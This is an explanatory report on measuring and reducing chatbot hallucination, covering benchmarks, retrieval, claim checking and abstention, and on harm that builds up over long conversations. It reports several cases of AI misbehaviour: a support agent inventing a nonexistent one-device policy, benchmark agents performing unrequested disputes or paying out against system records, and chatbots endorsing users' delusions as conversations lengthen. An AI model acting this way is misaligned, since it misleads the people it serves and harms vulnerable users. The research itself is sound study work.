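| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 46.2 |

Nearly every claim with a missing source also counted as unsupported, so the first two columns overlap. The last column is the third minus the first, which leaves the claims that cite a real source incorrectly.

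With search, both models cited far fewer sources that don't exist. The share of claims that cited a real source but weren't supported by it also halved for Opus, but barely changed for GPT-5.2-thinking, from 47.2% to 46.2%. A reader who only checked whether GPT-5.2-thinking's sources existed would have found few problems, although about half its claims were unsupported.

Fan and colleagues give two likely reasons. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model could find a paper but not read its details. Claude also cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT cited more research papers. Opus may owe part of its lead to citing pages that it could read.

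### Errors over several turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to early errors cascading into later turns. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. The share ranged from just under 4% for Opus 4.5 (10 of 256) to 20% for GPT-5.2 without its thinking mode (34 of 166).

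Most bad references were not repeated, so repetition can explain only part of the rise. Later questions may also have been harder, since follow-ups tend to ask for more detail. Researchers could separate the two causes by correcting the first answer before continuing the conversation.

In programming, the rate fell over the three turns. Those conversations began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one special case, which left the model less room to make things up. Longer conversations are therefore not always riskier. An airline agent may become more reliable as a conversation moves from a general question about travelling with instruments to one particular booking, provided that it has the booking details.

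The length of the answer requested can also affect how often a model admits ignorance. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some obscure and some invented. The models declined to answer much more often than they did when writing long answers. They were better at declining questions about invented items than about obscure real ones, perhaps because a real item leaves some trace in the training text, which makes a guess more likely.

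More reasoning before answering helped some models but not others. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, so the number of false statements a user reads can go up even when the percentage stays level.

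The models tested in HalluHard all date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so its hallucination rates don't measure how often current agents hallucinate. No comparable figures for Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon appear to be public. Within the study, newer and larger models generally hallucinated less. For example, GPT-5.2 had an average hallucination rate of 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

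### Other counts, other rates

Some benchmarks report only the share of right answers, which does not show how often a model is wrong, because a model can also miss a point by declining to answer. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published results for FACTS, a suite of four tests that cover answering from memory, using web search, staying with a supplied text and describing images. Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* concluded that even the best model got facts wrong about a third of the time, which does not follow from that score. Opus 4.5 scored 73.2% with search but only 30.6% from memory. Anthropic's models of that period declined more often than their rivals on AA-Omniscience, so many of the points Opus 4.5 missed from memory may have been declined answers rather than false statements.

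Other tests check a model's answer against a document it has been given. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a leaderboard of this kind that the software company Vectara has kept since 2023. In this test, a true statement can count as a hallucination if the document doesn't contain it.

Even with the same definition and denominator, the error rate depends on the mix of questions. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about small simulated worlds, including a grid of rooms with doors, fires and floods. The simulator holds the true state of the world, so the test can mark answers automatically. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was wrong on 5.0% of the grid questions overall, but on 0.4% of those about what it could observe directly and 25.3% of those about what an action would cause. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company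 Moonshot, was wrong on 9.3% of the grid questions overall and 47.4% of those about what an action would cause.

The overall figures pool all the questions, so a test with more questions about cause and effect would have given both models higher error rates. The difference between question types could matter to an airline, whose agent may read a booking correctly and still be wrong about what happens to the return flight if the passenger skips the outbound one.

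### The same question on different days

A benchmark that uses each question only once, as AA-Omniscience does, cannot distinguish a model that always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong from one that gets every question wrong one time in ten. Both have an error rate of 10%. A designer can find the first model's mistakes and write fixed answers for those questions, but the second model may pass a check one day and fail it the next.

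Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for this problem by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which appeared in October 2026, covers 22 questions, from simple matters of fact to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
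- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

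The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. Their most consequential fault was presenting old information as current. They could miss a change to a policy or figure, even when the answer affected someone's rights or benefits. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The chatbots varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. Clear inconsistencies were rare, though one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

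Many of these answers would once have been right, or are right for some readers. A chatbot may give someone in Scotland a rule that is accurate for England. A test that checks only whether any source supports a claim could pass such an answer, so evaluators also need to check whether the answer is current and applies where the user lives. Researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested models on everyday questions about public services and also reported high levels of inconsistency.

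Twenty-two questions are enough to show that a fault exists but too few to estimate how common it is. The choice of questions can also change how reliable the chatbots appear. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online, sometimes after the charity had published a correction. In the same month, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) described a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The findings are compatible, since a new fake image may lack the many published rebuttals that a well-known propaganda story can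 have.

### What ordinary users ask

None of these tests estimates how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. That rate depends on how common each kind of question is and how often the agent gets it wrong. Suppose an agent is wrong on 30% of hard questions and 1% of easy ones. Its overall error rate is 1.6% if one question in fifty is hard, but 15.5% if half are.

Benchmark designers choose hard questions because easy ones no longer separate the models. Artificial Analysis discards questions that have become too easy, and Fan and colleagues looked for specialised subjects where mistakes matter. The error rates on these benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but they probably overstate how often someone asking about cooking or holiday plans will be misled. They may be much closer to the rate for a lawyer who asks about obscure cases all day.

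Questions from real users help measure everyday error rates only if those users are typical. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz gave five leading models 1,000 claims that people had submitted to its platform, and the models disagreed on 63% of them. At least one model must have been wrong each time, but the figure does not identify which one or measure how often any single model was wrong. People also tend to send a fact-checker claims they already doubt, so these claims too are likely to be harder than those in everyday conversation.

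The percentages also give every error the same weight. In HalluHard, citing a court case with the wrong year counts as much as inventing what the court decided, and in AA-Omniscience, a wrong date in art history counts as much as a wrong fact about a medicine. To estimate the risk of a particular agent, a designer also needs a sample of what its users actually ask and a judgement of how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

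## What do retrieval, fixed answers and admitting ignorance achieve?

Suppose an airline refunds basic economy tickets in full for 24 hours after booking and gives a voucher after that. A passenger with such a ticket, bought 20 hours ago, asks the airline's conversational agent whether they would get their money back if they cancelled. A model answering from memory may well give another airline's rule.

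To prevent this, designers can give the model the airline's own documents, let ordinary program code decide the refund and print approved wording, or have the agent decline to answer or ask a question when it is unsure.

### Looking up the answer first

The passenger's message makes a poor search query, because it mentions neither a ticket type nor a flight. A typical agent with retrieval therefore works in five steps:

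1. A model rewrites the latest turn as a question that stands alone: "Can a passenger who cancels a basic-economy ticket get a refund?"
2. A search program compares that question with the airline's documents, which the designer has cut into passages. It matches words, or compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
3. A slower model puts the best matches in order.
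4. The language model receives the top few passages along with the conversation and writes a reply from them.
5. It cites the passage behind each claim.

In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rewriting improves retrieval. They used human-written conversations, averaging eight turns, about documents that included bank and telephone company websites. They defined recall as the share of relevant passages that appear in the top five results. With their best search program, rewriting raised recall from 0.40 to 0.49 overall, and from 0.39 to 0.52 for questions that made no sense without the earlier turns.

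That still leaves about half the relevant passages outside the top five. On the bank websites, recall was only 0.32, probably because several banks have near-identical pages about checking accounts and credit cards. Mixing search methods helps somewhat. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) combined word matching, embeddings, rewriting and reordering in a competition based on the same family of tests. The system scored 0.545 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.480 for the strongest baseline.

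In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) reported early evidence that retrieval reduces hallucination in dialogue. They gave a small language model access to Wikipedia, and researchers from their own laboratory assessed 100 replies from each version. The share of replies containing something false was 68.2% without retrieval and between 7.9% and 21.5% with it, depending on the design. In a chat about Elvis Presley, the model without retrieval named "Love Me Do", a Beatles song, as its favourite Elvis song and dated it to 1999. A version with retrieval named "Heartbreak Hotel" and gave the correct year.

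When Shuster and colleagues raised the number of retrieved documents from 5 to 25, the hallucination rate of their best design rose from 7.9% to 19.8%.

### Checking the draft claim by claim

A model that has the right passages can still add things from memory. WikiChat, a chatbot that Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) built on GPT-4 and Wikipedia, deals with this by checking what the model writes. Its seven stages fall into two branches and a final assembly.

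In the first branch, the model writes a search query, including the period the user is asking about, and summarises the retrieved passages as bullet points. In the second, it answers from memory, then splits the answer into claims and rewords each so that it makes sense alone. The search program fetches two passages per claim. The model labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecided, and the program keeps only the supported ones. The model then drafts a reply from the bullet points and the supported claims, criticises the draft and revises it. If both branches produce nothing, the reply is a version of "Sorry, I'm not sure".

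Crowdworkers judged the claims that WikiChat and plain GPT-4 made in simulated conversations. The figures are the percentages that Wikipedia supported.

| Topic | GPT-4 | WikiChat |
|---|---|---|
| Widely read articles | 94.9 | 98.8 |
| Obscure articles | 56.0 | 94.6 |
| Recent events | 47.5 | 98.5 |
| All | 66.1 | 97.3 |

On average, about a third of the claims the models wrote from memory failed the check. The comparison favours WikiChat a little, because true claims missing from Wikipedia counted against GPT-4, while WikiChat had already filtered its claims against Wikipedia. The gap on obscure and recent topics is too wide for this bias to explain.

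Semnani and colleagues also had 40 people each chat with one of the two programs about a recent topic. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's, yet participants' average ratings were close, at 3.8 and 3.4 out of 5. Six people complained that WikiChat had not answered them directly, but Wikipedia lacked the information they had asked for. Some people who praised GPT-4 did not notice that it had made several false statements.

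If the airline's agent drafts "Yes, you'll get a full refund, and the money will arrive in three days", this kind of check removes the claim about three days unless a passage states it. The check also needs several more model calls, which add delay.

Both studies used models that are now obsolete. In HalluHard, web search roughly halved the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, but left it at 30%. The remaining errors have different causes, and fixing one cause does little to reduce errors from the others.

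### The wrong passage

People rarely put a whole question into one message. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested how this affects answers by asking 750 questions that each need several facts, both all at once and one clue at a time. They ran ten models with seven search methods and scored the overlap between each answer and the correct one. Revealing the clues gradually lowered the score by 11.7% on average when the program searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest.

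Some of the loss came from the search. Some search methods returned worse results when a precise question was reworded as a string of casual clues, even when all the clues arrived in one message. In other cases, the program found the evidence over several turns, but the model failed to combine it. Conversation also lowered scores by 17% without retrieval, so better search cannot remove the whole loss.

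The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points in conversation. An airline that tests its search on complete questions from its own help pages can therefore choose the wrong method. For some methods, repeating the earlier clues in each new message nearly eliminated this loss, and an agent can easily do this without showing the user.

### The outdated passage

Suppose the airline's collection still holds an old page that lists basic-economy tickets as never refundable. Embedding search can barely distinguish it from the new page. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions are almost equally similar to the question. If the search returns the old page, the agent wrongly denies the passenger a refund. A claim check does not catch the error, because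 the old page supports the reply.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or platform policy had reversed. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly on its own, this time giving it a document that had once been right. Llama models switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time and Qwen models 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5, a stronger model, had got right.

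Designers of retrieval agents routinely tell the model to stick to the documents because that discourages it from making things up, but the same instruction makes an outdated document more dangerous. The risk for an airline is also higher than these figures suggest, since the model has probably never learned the airline's refund rules and so has no correct answer to use instead.

In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and changed only the date of the question. The models mostly failed to work out from the dates that the guidance no longer applied. Once the prompt stated when it had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An airline that cannot delete its old pages should therefore mark each one with its expiry date.

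Designers can also improve the search itself. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. *VersionRAG* (2025) records which document replaced which, and reached 90% accuracy on its own test questions, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

### The right passage, misreported

The agent can find the current page and still tell the passenger that the refund is available until 24 hours before departure, when the limit on the page is 24 hours after booking. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models answered a noticeable share of questions wrongly even when the passages contained all the information needed, and better search cannot fix those errors. Meng and Ilvovsky's competition results also suggest that good retrieval does not ensure good answers, since they came third of 38 teams at finding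 passages but fifteenth of 29 at answering from them.

A claim check can catch a misreported rule if the checking model does not misread the passage in the same way. When one sentence can cost the airline or the passenger a lot of money, a designer may prefer not to let the model write it.

### Fixed rules and approved wording

In this design the language model does only what the older language-understanding part did, though it handles far more varied phrasing. It turns "If I just cancel it, do I get my money back?" into a command, such as a request for a refund quote on the Friday booking. Ordinary code then looks up the time of booking, finds that 20 hours have passed and applies the 24-hour rule. It takes the refund amount from the booking database and fills in a sentence that the airline has approved: "If you cancel before 18:10 today, we will refund £214 to your card."

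The code can also hold back a command until the user has supplied the details the command needs, as in the older form-filling agents. Acikgoz and colleagues give the example of a restaurant booking.

If the model only chooses commands, and rules and approved texts supply the answers, it cannot invent a refund policy. It can still choose the wrong command. If it mistakes a passenger's question about a refund for a request to cancel, the agent may cancel the ticket before the passenger learns how much they would get back, so the code should require the passenger to confirm before cancelling. A rule or an approved text can also be wrong or out of date. Every passenger then gets the same wrong answer, but an engineer can find the fault and correct it once for everyone.

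Fixed rules also bring back the inflexibility of the older design. Suppose the passenger adds, "My daughter paid half of it with a voucher, and I was only flying for a funeral." If no command covers this, the agent has to pass the passenger to a person or fall back on retrieval and its risks. Someone also has to write each new rule, test it against the others and keep it current. That effort is easiest to justify for a few frequent questions where mistakes are expensive, such as those about refunds, prices and eligibility.

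Little evidence directly compares the two approaches. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) used a simulated bank to compare an agent whose steps the designers had programmed with one that read its procedures from three instruction files. The agent with the instruction files did better when both received the right documents, but every agent performed much worse when the search results were poor. The study did not test approved wording, so the case for using it rests mainly on the model having no opportunity to misstate the policy.

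### Declining to answer, or asking first

To decide when to abstain, a program needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It can use the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens, although these also fall when the same fact can be worded well in several ways. It can generate the answer several times and count how often the versions agree, which takes more computation and misses any error the model makes consistently. It can also prompt the model to rate its own confidence, which takes little computation, but answers rated 90% certain are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten.

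An agent that uses retrieval can also consider whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues had a model judge this, and its judgements matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. When the passages fell short, the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, were more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain. But they still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, so an agent that declined whenever its passages were insufficient would lose many correct answers. Combining the judgement with the model's confidence worked better, and the share of given answers that were correct rose by up to 10%.

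The designer then sets a threshold below which the agent declines to answer. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 questions to illustrate the effect of raising the threshold.

| Illustrative figures | Answer if at least 50% confident | Answer if at least 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 780 | 600 |
| Answered wrongly | 100 | 20 |
| Declined | 120 | 380 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 11% | 3% |

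The higher threshold prevents 80 wrong answers but loses 180 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a right one does good. A false promise of a refund probably does that much harm, but a slightly wrong description of the in-flight menu does not, so one agent may need different thresholds for different subjects. Because confidence scores are unreliable, the safest way to set the thresholds is to run the agent on a few hundred past questions with known answers and count the errors that remain at each threshold.

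An otherwise good agent can perform badly if it is not designed to abstain. The system in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) ranked second of 38 teams at finding passages in the same competition, but twentieth of 29 when it also had to write the answers. Its designers attribute the lower ranking mainly to not providing for questions that the documents could not answer. Models have become better at handling such questions. None handled them well in *MTRAG* (2025), but a year later Rosenthal and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models often replied that they had no answer.

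The models consistently did badly on ambiguous questions. Although the prompt told them to say when they needed clarification, they tended to pick a plausible reading and answer it. For example, "cancel it" is ambiguous if a passenger has two bookings, and a confident answer about the wrong ticket doesn't help them.

Rosenthal and colleagues wrote their model replies according to how many possible meanings a question has. If there are two or three, the agent briefly answers each and asks which one the user meant. If there are four to eight, it lists the options, and if there are more, it only asks what the user meant. Following the first pattern, the agent would tell the passenger with two bookings, "Your Friday ticket qualifies for a full refund and your return ticket for a voucher. Which would you like to cancel?" The question takes the passenger very little effort because the reply already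 includes the useful information.

### When an agent gets its company's policy wrong

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt applied after he flew and did not receive the reduction.

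In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had denied liability for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that a customer has no reason to check one part of the site against another.

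Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model, although people often cite the case as an example of one hallucinating. The chat took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The reply may have been a fixed text that nobody had compared with the policy page. The case is therefore evidence about who pays when an agent misinforms a customer, not about how LLMs behave.

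A clearer example of an invented policy comes from the support agent of Cursor, an AI program for writing code. In April 2025 some users found that Cursor logged them out whenever they switched computers. One emailed support and got a reply, signed "Sam", saying that a subscription covered only one device for security reasons. Sam was an AI agent, and the policy did not exist. The user posted the reply online, and others said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised and said that a change meant to make logins more secure had probably caused the logouts, and that the company would label AI replies to support emails from then on.

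Each of the three designs could have stopped that reply. A claim check would have found no passage supporting a one-device rule, and an agent limited to approved wording could not have stated one. Abstaining would also have been right, because the true cause was a fault that the company had not yet documented. A label advising customers to be careful does not correct the answer.

### A simulated bank with 698 documents

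τ-Banking, a test introduced in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), shows most clearly how well current agents handle a company's own rules. It is set in an imaginary online bank with 698 documents on its products and internal procedures. In each of 97 tasks, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to dispute a payment or replace a card. A task draws on 18.6 documents on average and needs between 1 and 33 tool calls. Some tools are mentioned only in the documents, so an agent must find the right page before it can use them. At the end, a program compares the bank's database with the correct result, so an agent that leaves the wrong balance fails even if the conversation was pleasant.

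The table shows how often agents succeeded in March 2026, depending on how they got at the documents.

| Access to the documents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% on average |
| All 698 in the prompt | about 12% at best |
| Search | 25.5% at best |
| Only the documents the task needs | 39.7% at best |

Search clearly beat putting everything into the prompt, which fits the older finding that adding documents can increase errors. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7% of tasks with its best search method and 39.7% when the researchers gave it exactly the right documents. It still failed about three in five tasks with those documents, so most of its failures came from using the information badly.

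In about 23% of the failures that Shi and colleagues analysed, the agent searched inefficiently or assumed something when it should have asked. For example, when a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards. In about 4% of the failures, the agent believed the customer too readily. In one task, the bank's system showed that a dispute was still under review, but many agents paid out the money when the customer insisted that the bank had approved it.

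The best listed score on τ-Banking has doubled since March, but the leading model still fails about half the tasks. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents and created the test, has made it part of a larger suite called τ³-Bench. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 37.4%, or 20.6% when a task counts only if the model completes it on all four attempts. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 is not in the top three, either because it scored lower or because Artificial Analysis had not run it.

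Agents do much better when the rules fit into the prompt. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the leading model scored 80% in November 2026 on an updated version of the airline test by Yao and colleagues. A small airline with a short rulebook can therefore expect more from its agent than a bank with hundreds of linked documents.

According to Sierra, the strongest agents keep searching as the conversation changes, while weak ones search once at the start. The strongest also search more precisely. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, against 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and succeeded more often. Other models commonly completed the right actions and then added one that nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. Code that blocks any dispute the customer has not confirmed would prevent that error, but retrieving more documents would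 not.

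## How does an agent come to say something harmful?

Some replies, such as abuse, encouragement to self-harm or bad medical advice, do harm that is much harder to repair than a misstated refund rule, for which the airline can usually compensate the customer. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, sorted these harmful replies into three patterns, which they called the instigator, the yea-sayer and the impostor.

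An agent is an instigator when it produces the harmful content itself. Alana, an early social chatbot, read out a news article with the line "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which might amuse an adult but upset a small child.

An agent acts as a yea-sayer when it goes along with something harmful that the user has said. When researchers told Zo, a Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". Such replies can be harmless in other contexts. For example, "I agree with you!" is friendly unless the user has just said something hateful.

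An agent acts as an impostor when it gives advice in a situation that calls for a doctor or an emergency service. In one test, a person told Siri that they were taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri replied, "I've set your chronic back pain one alarm for 10:00 P.M." The person concluded that drinking was safe until ten, and the researchers rated the potential harm as death.

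An agent can learn to insult people from the web pages and social-media posts in its training data. Removing the worst of that text helps prevent insults, but it does much less to stop the agent from agreeing with hateful statements or giving medical advice as if it were a doctor. To avoid those two failures, the agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in, and its tendency to agree with users makes these failures more likely. Dinan and colleagues cite a model trained on filtered conversations that produced less offensive language but still responded badly when users abused it.

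Dinan and colleagues also call the first pattern the Tay effect, after a chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016. Microsoft shut Tay down the same month because it was producing offensive language, some of which users had deliberately provoked. Tay's worst messages were offensive on their own, so a reviewer could have spotted them without reading the rest of the conversation.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

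In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave disturbing replies late in a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a commentary on how to test chatbots for mental-health risks, recounts that Microsoft acknowledged long chats were more likely to stray from the intended tone and temporarily capped their length. The model bases each reply on the transcript so far, so a cap limits how much drift can build up there and influence later replies.

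Harm can also build up over several replies, even if a reviewer would approve each one. Suppose someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks an agent whether a door handle could have contaminated them. The agent answers, kindly and correctly, that the risk is tiny. The person feels better for a few minutes and then asks about the light switch. The repeated reassurance keeps the compulsion going.

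*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes similar loops for other conditions. Someone in a manic state describes exciting plans that leave little time for sleep, the agent is enthusiastic, and the person sleeps even less. Someone with psychosis suspects the neighbours of spying, the agent treats the suspicion as reasonable, and the person offers more elaborate evidence. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) likewise argues that each reply may seem benign while the whole conversation shows that the user is becoming seriously ill.

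In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later.

OpenAI published that post on 26 August 2025, the same day that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT, after months of conversation with their son, gave him instructions for suicide and offered to help him write a note. These are one side's claims, so they are weaker evidence of how ChatGPT behaves than a controlled test would be.

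OpenAI ran such a test itself, with conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version was more stable. Further training can therefore reduce the decline.

### Thirty simulated users and nine chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a testing program that Weilnhammer and colleagues built to look for these loops. They created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, getting permission to do something risky or relying on the chatbot for closeness.

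A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots. Each of the 810 conversations lasted at most ten turns. Another language model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on several kinds of risk, including a general measure of concerning behaviour.

Concerning behaviour by the chatbot tended to increase as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. But the conversations followed four courses. Some stayed at low risk throughout, some worsened gradually, some worsened after the first turn and stayed that way, and some worsened and then recovered.

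The increase alone does not show that the chatbots' earlier replies caused the later ones. The simulated users were there to probe for failures, so they may have pushed harder as the conversation went on. A further experiment provides better evidence. According to the University of Oxford, replacing one concerning reply early in a conversation made the following exchanges safer. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that the effect persisted for five more turns.

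Newer chatbots generally scored better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Sonnet 4.5 also simulated the users, so it might have ranked first partly because its own style of conversation was easier for it to handle.

The study also found that different kinds of harm do not always increase or decrease together. Risks with depressed or insecurely attached users more often involved dependence and reassurance, while risks with manic or psychotic users more often involved harm to others and stigma. A developer who reduces one kind of harm can therefore make another worse, and a single safety score would not show this.

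### One long conversation continued by five models

Ten turns is short compared with the reported cases, which often run to hundreds or thousands of exchanges. Many of these cases involve delusions, false beliefs that a person holds despite clear evidence against them. The press calls them "AI psychosis", although most lack the hallucinations and disordered thinking of a full psychotic illness.

For *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) first created a longer conversation, of 116 turns. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, and GPT-5 Instant wrote the other side. By the end, the model had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee collect evidence for his belief.

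The researchers then gave this transcript to five other models as if each had written Anima's replies. They followed it with a test message, such as Lee's plan to stop his psychiatric medication or to cut off his family. Each model answered 12 such messages once with no earlier conversation, once after the first 50 turns and once after all 116. Four more messages made sense only after the whole conversation.

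Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on eight behaviours, without knowing which model had written it. Four behaviours were risky, such as accepting the delusion as true or adding to it, and four were protective, such as questioning the belief or suggesting outside help. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Risk | Safety | Significant changes as the conversation grew |
|---|---|---|---|
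| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose, safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose, risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, changed the most. Its average risk score was 0.77 with no earlier conversation, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. When asked whether it was conscious, it denied having emotions or consciousness at the start, but called itself "an emergent mind" after the full transcript. Grok had less room to get worse, since it already scored 1.65 with no earlier conversation.

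GPT-5.2 and Claude became more protective. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 declined to present the simulation as literally true. It offered to help him write instead that his thoughts had become overwhelming and that he could not cope alone. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes this reply. Claude sometimes took responsibility for the earlier replies it seemed to have written, which made a change of direction less likely to feel like a betrayal.

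A long transcript can make a model's replies more or less harmful, because it contains both a pattern to continue and evidence that the user is unwell. The replies get worse with length if the model mainly continues the pattern, but a model that treats Lee's messages as possible symptoms has far more evidence at turn 116 than at turn 1.

These results come from one story and, for most combinations, one reply. The researchers repeated two combinations five more times and got mostly the same response, so chance probably does not explain the gap between the two groups of models. Other stories might still produce different results. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* also criticises the study for testing only five models and letting the script adapt to the chatbot's replies.

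### Real conversations that ended badly

Evidence from real users is less reassuring. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusions, from using chatbots. At every user message, the model read the original conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. A language model then checked the reply for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings and discouraging self-harm.

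Newer models did much better on some measures. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3% of the checks and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant checks, compared with 25.0% for the chatbots in the original conversations. But newer or larger models did not do better on every measure. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours, such as romantic affinity, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Small differences mean little, because the judging method agreed with human labels only 77.9% of the time.

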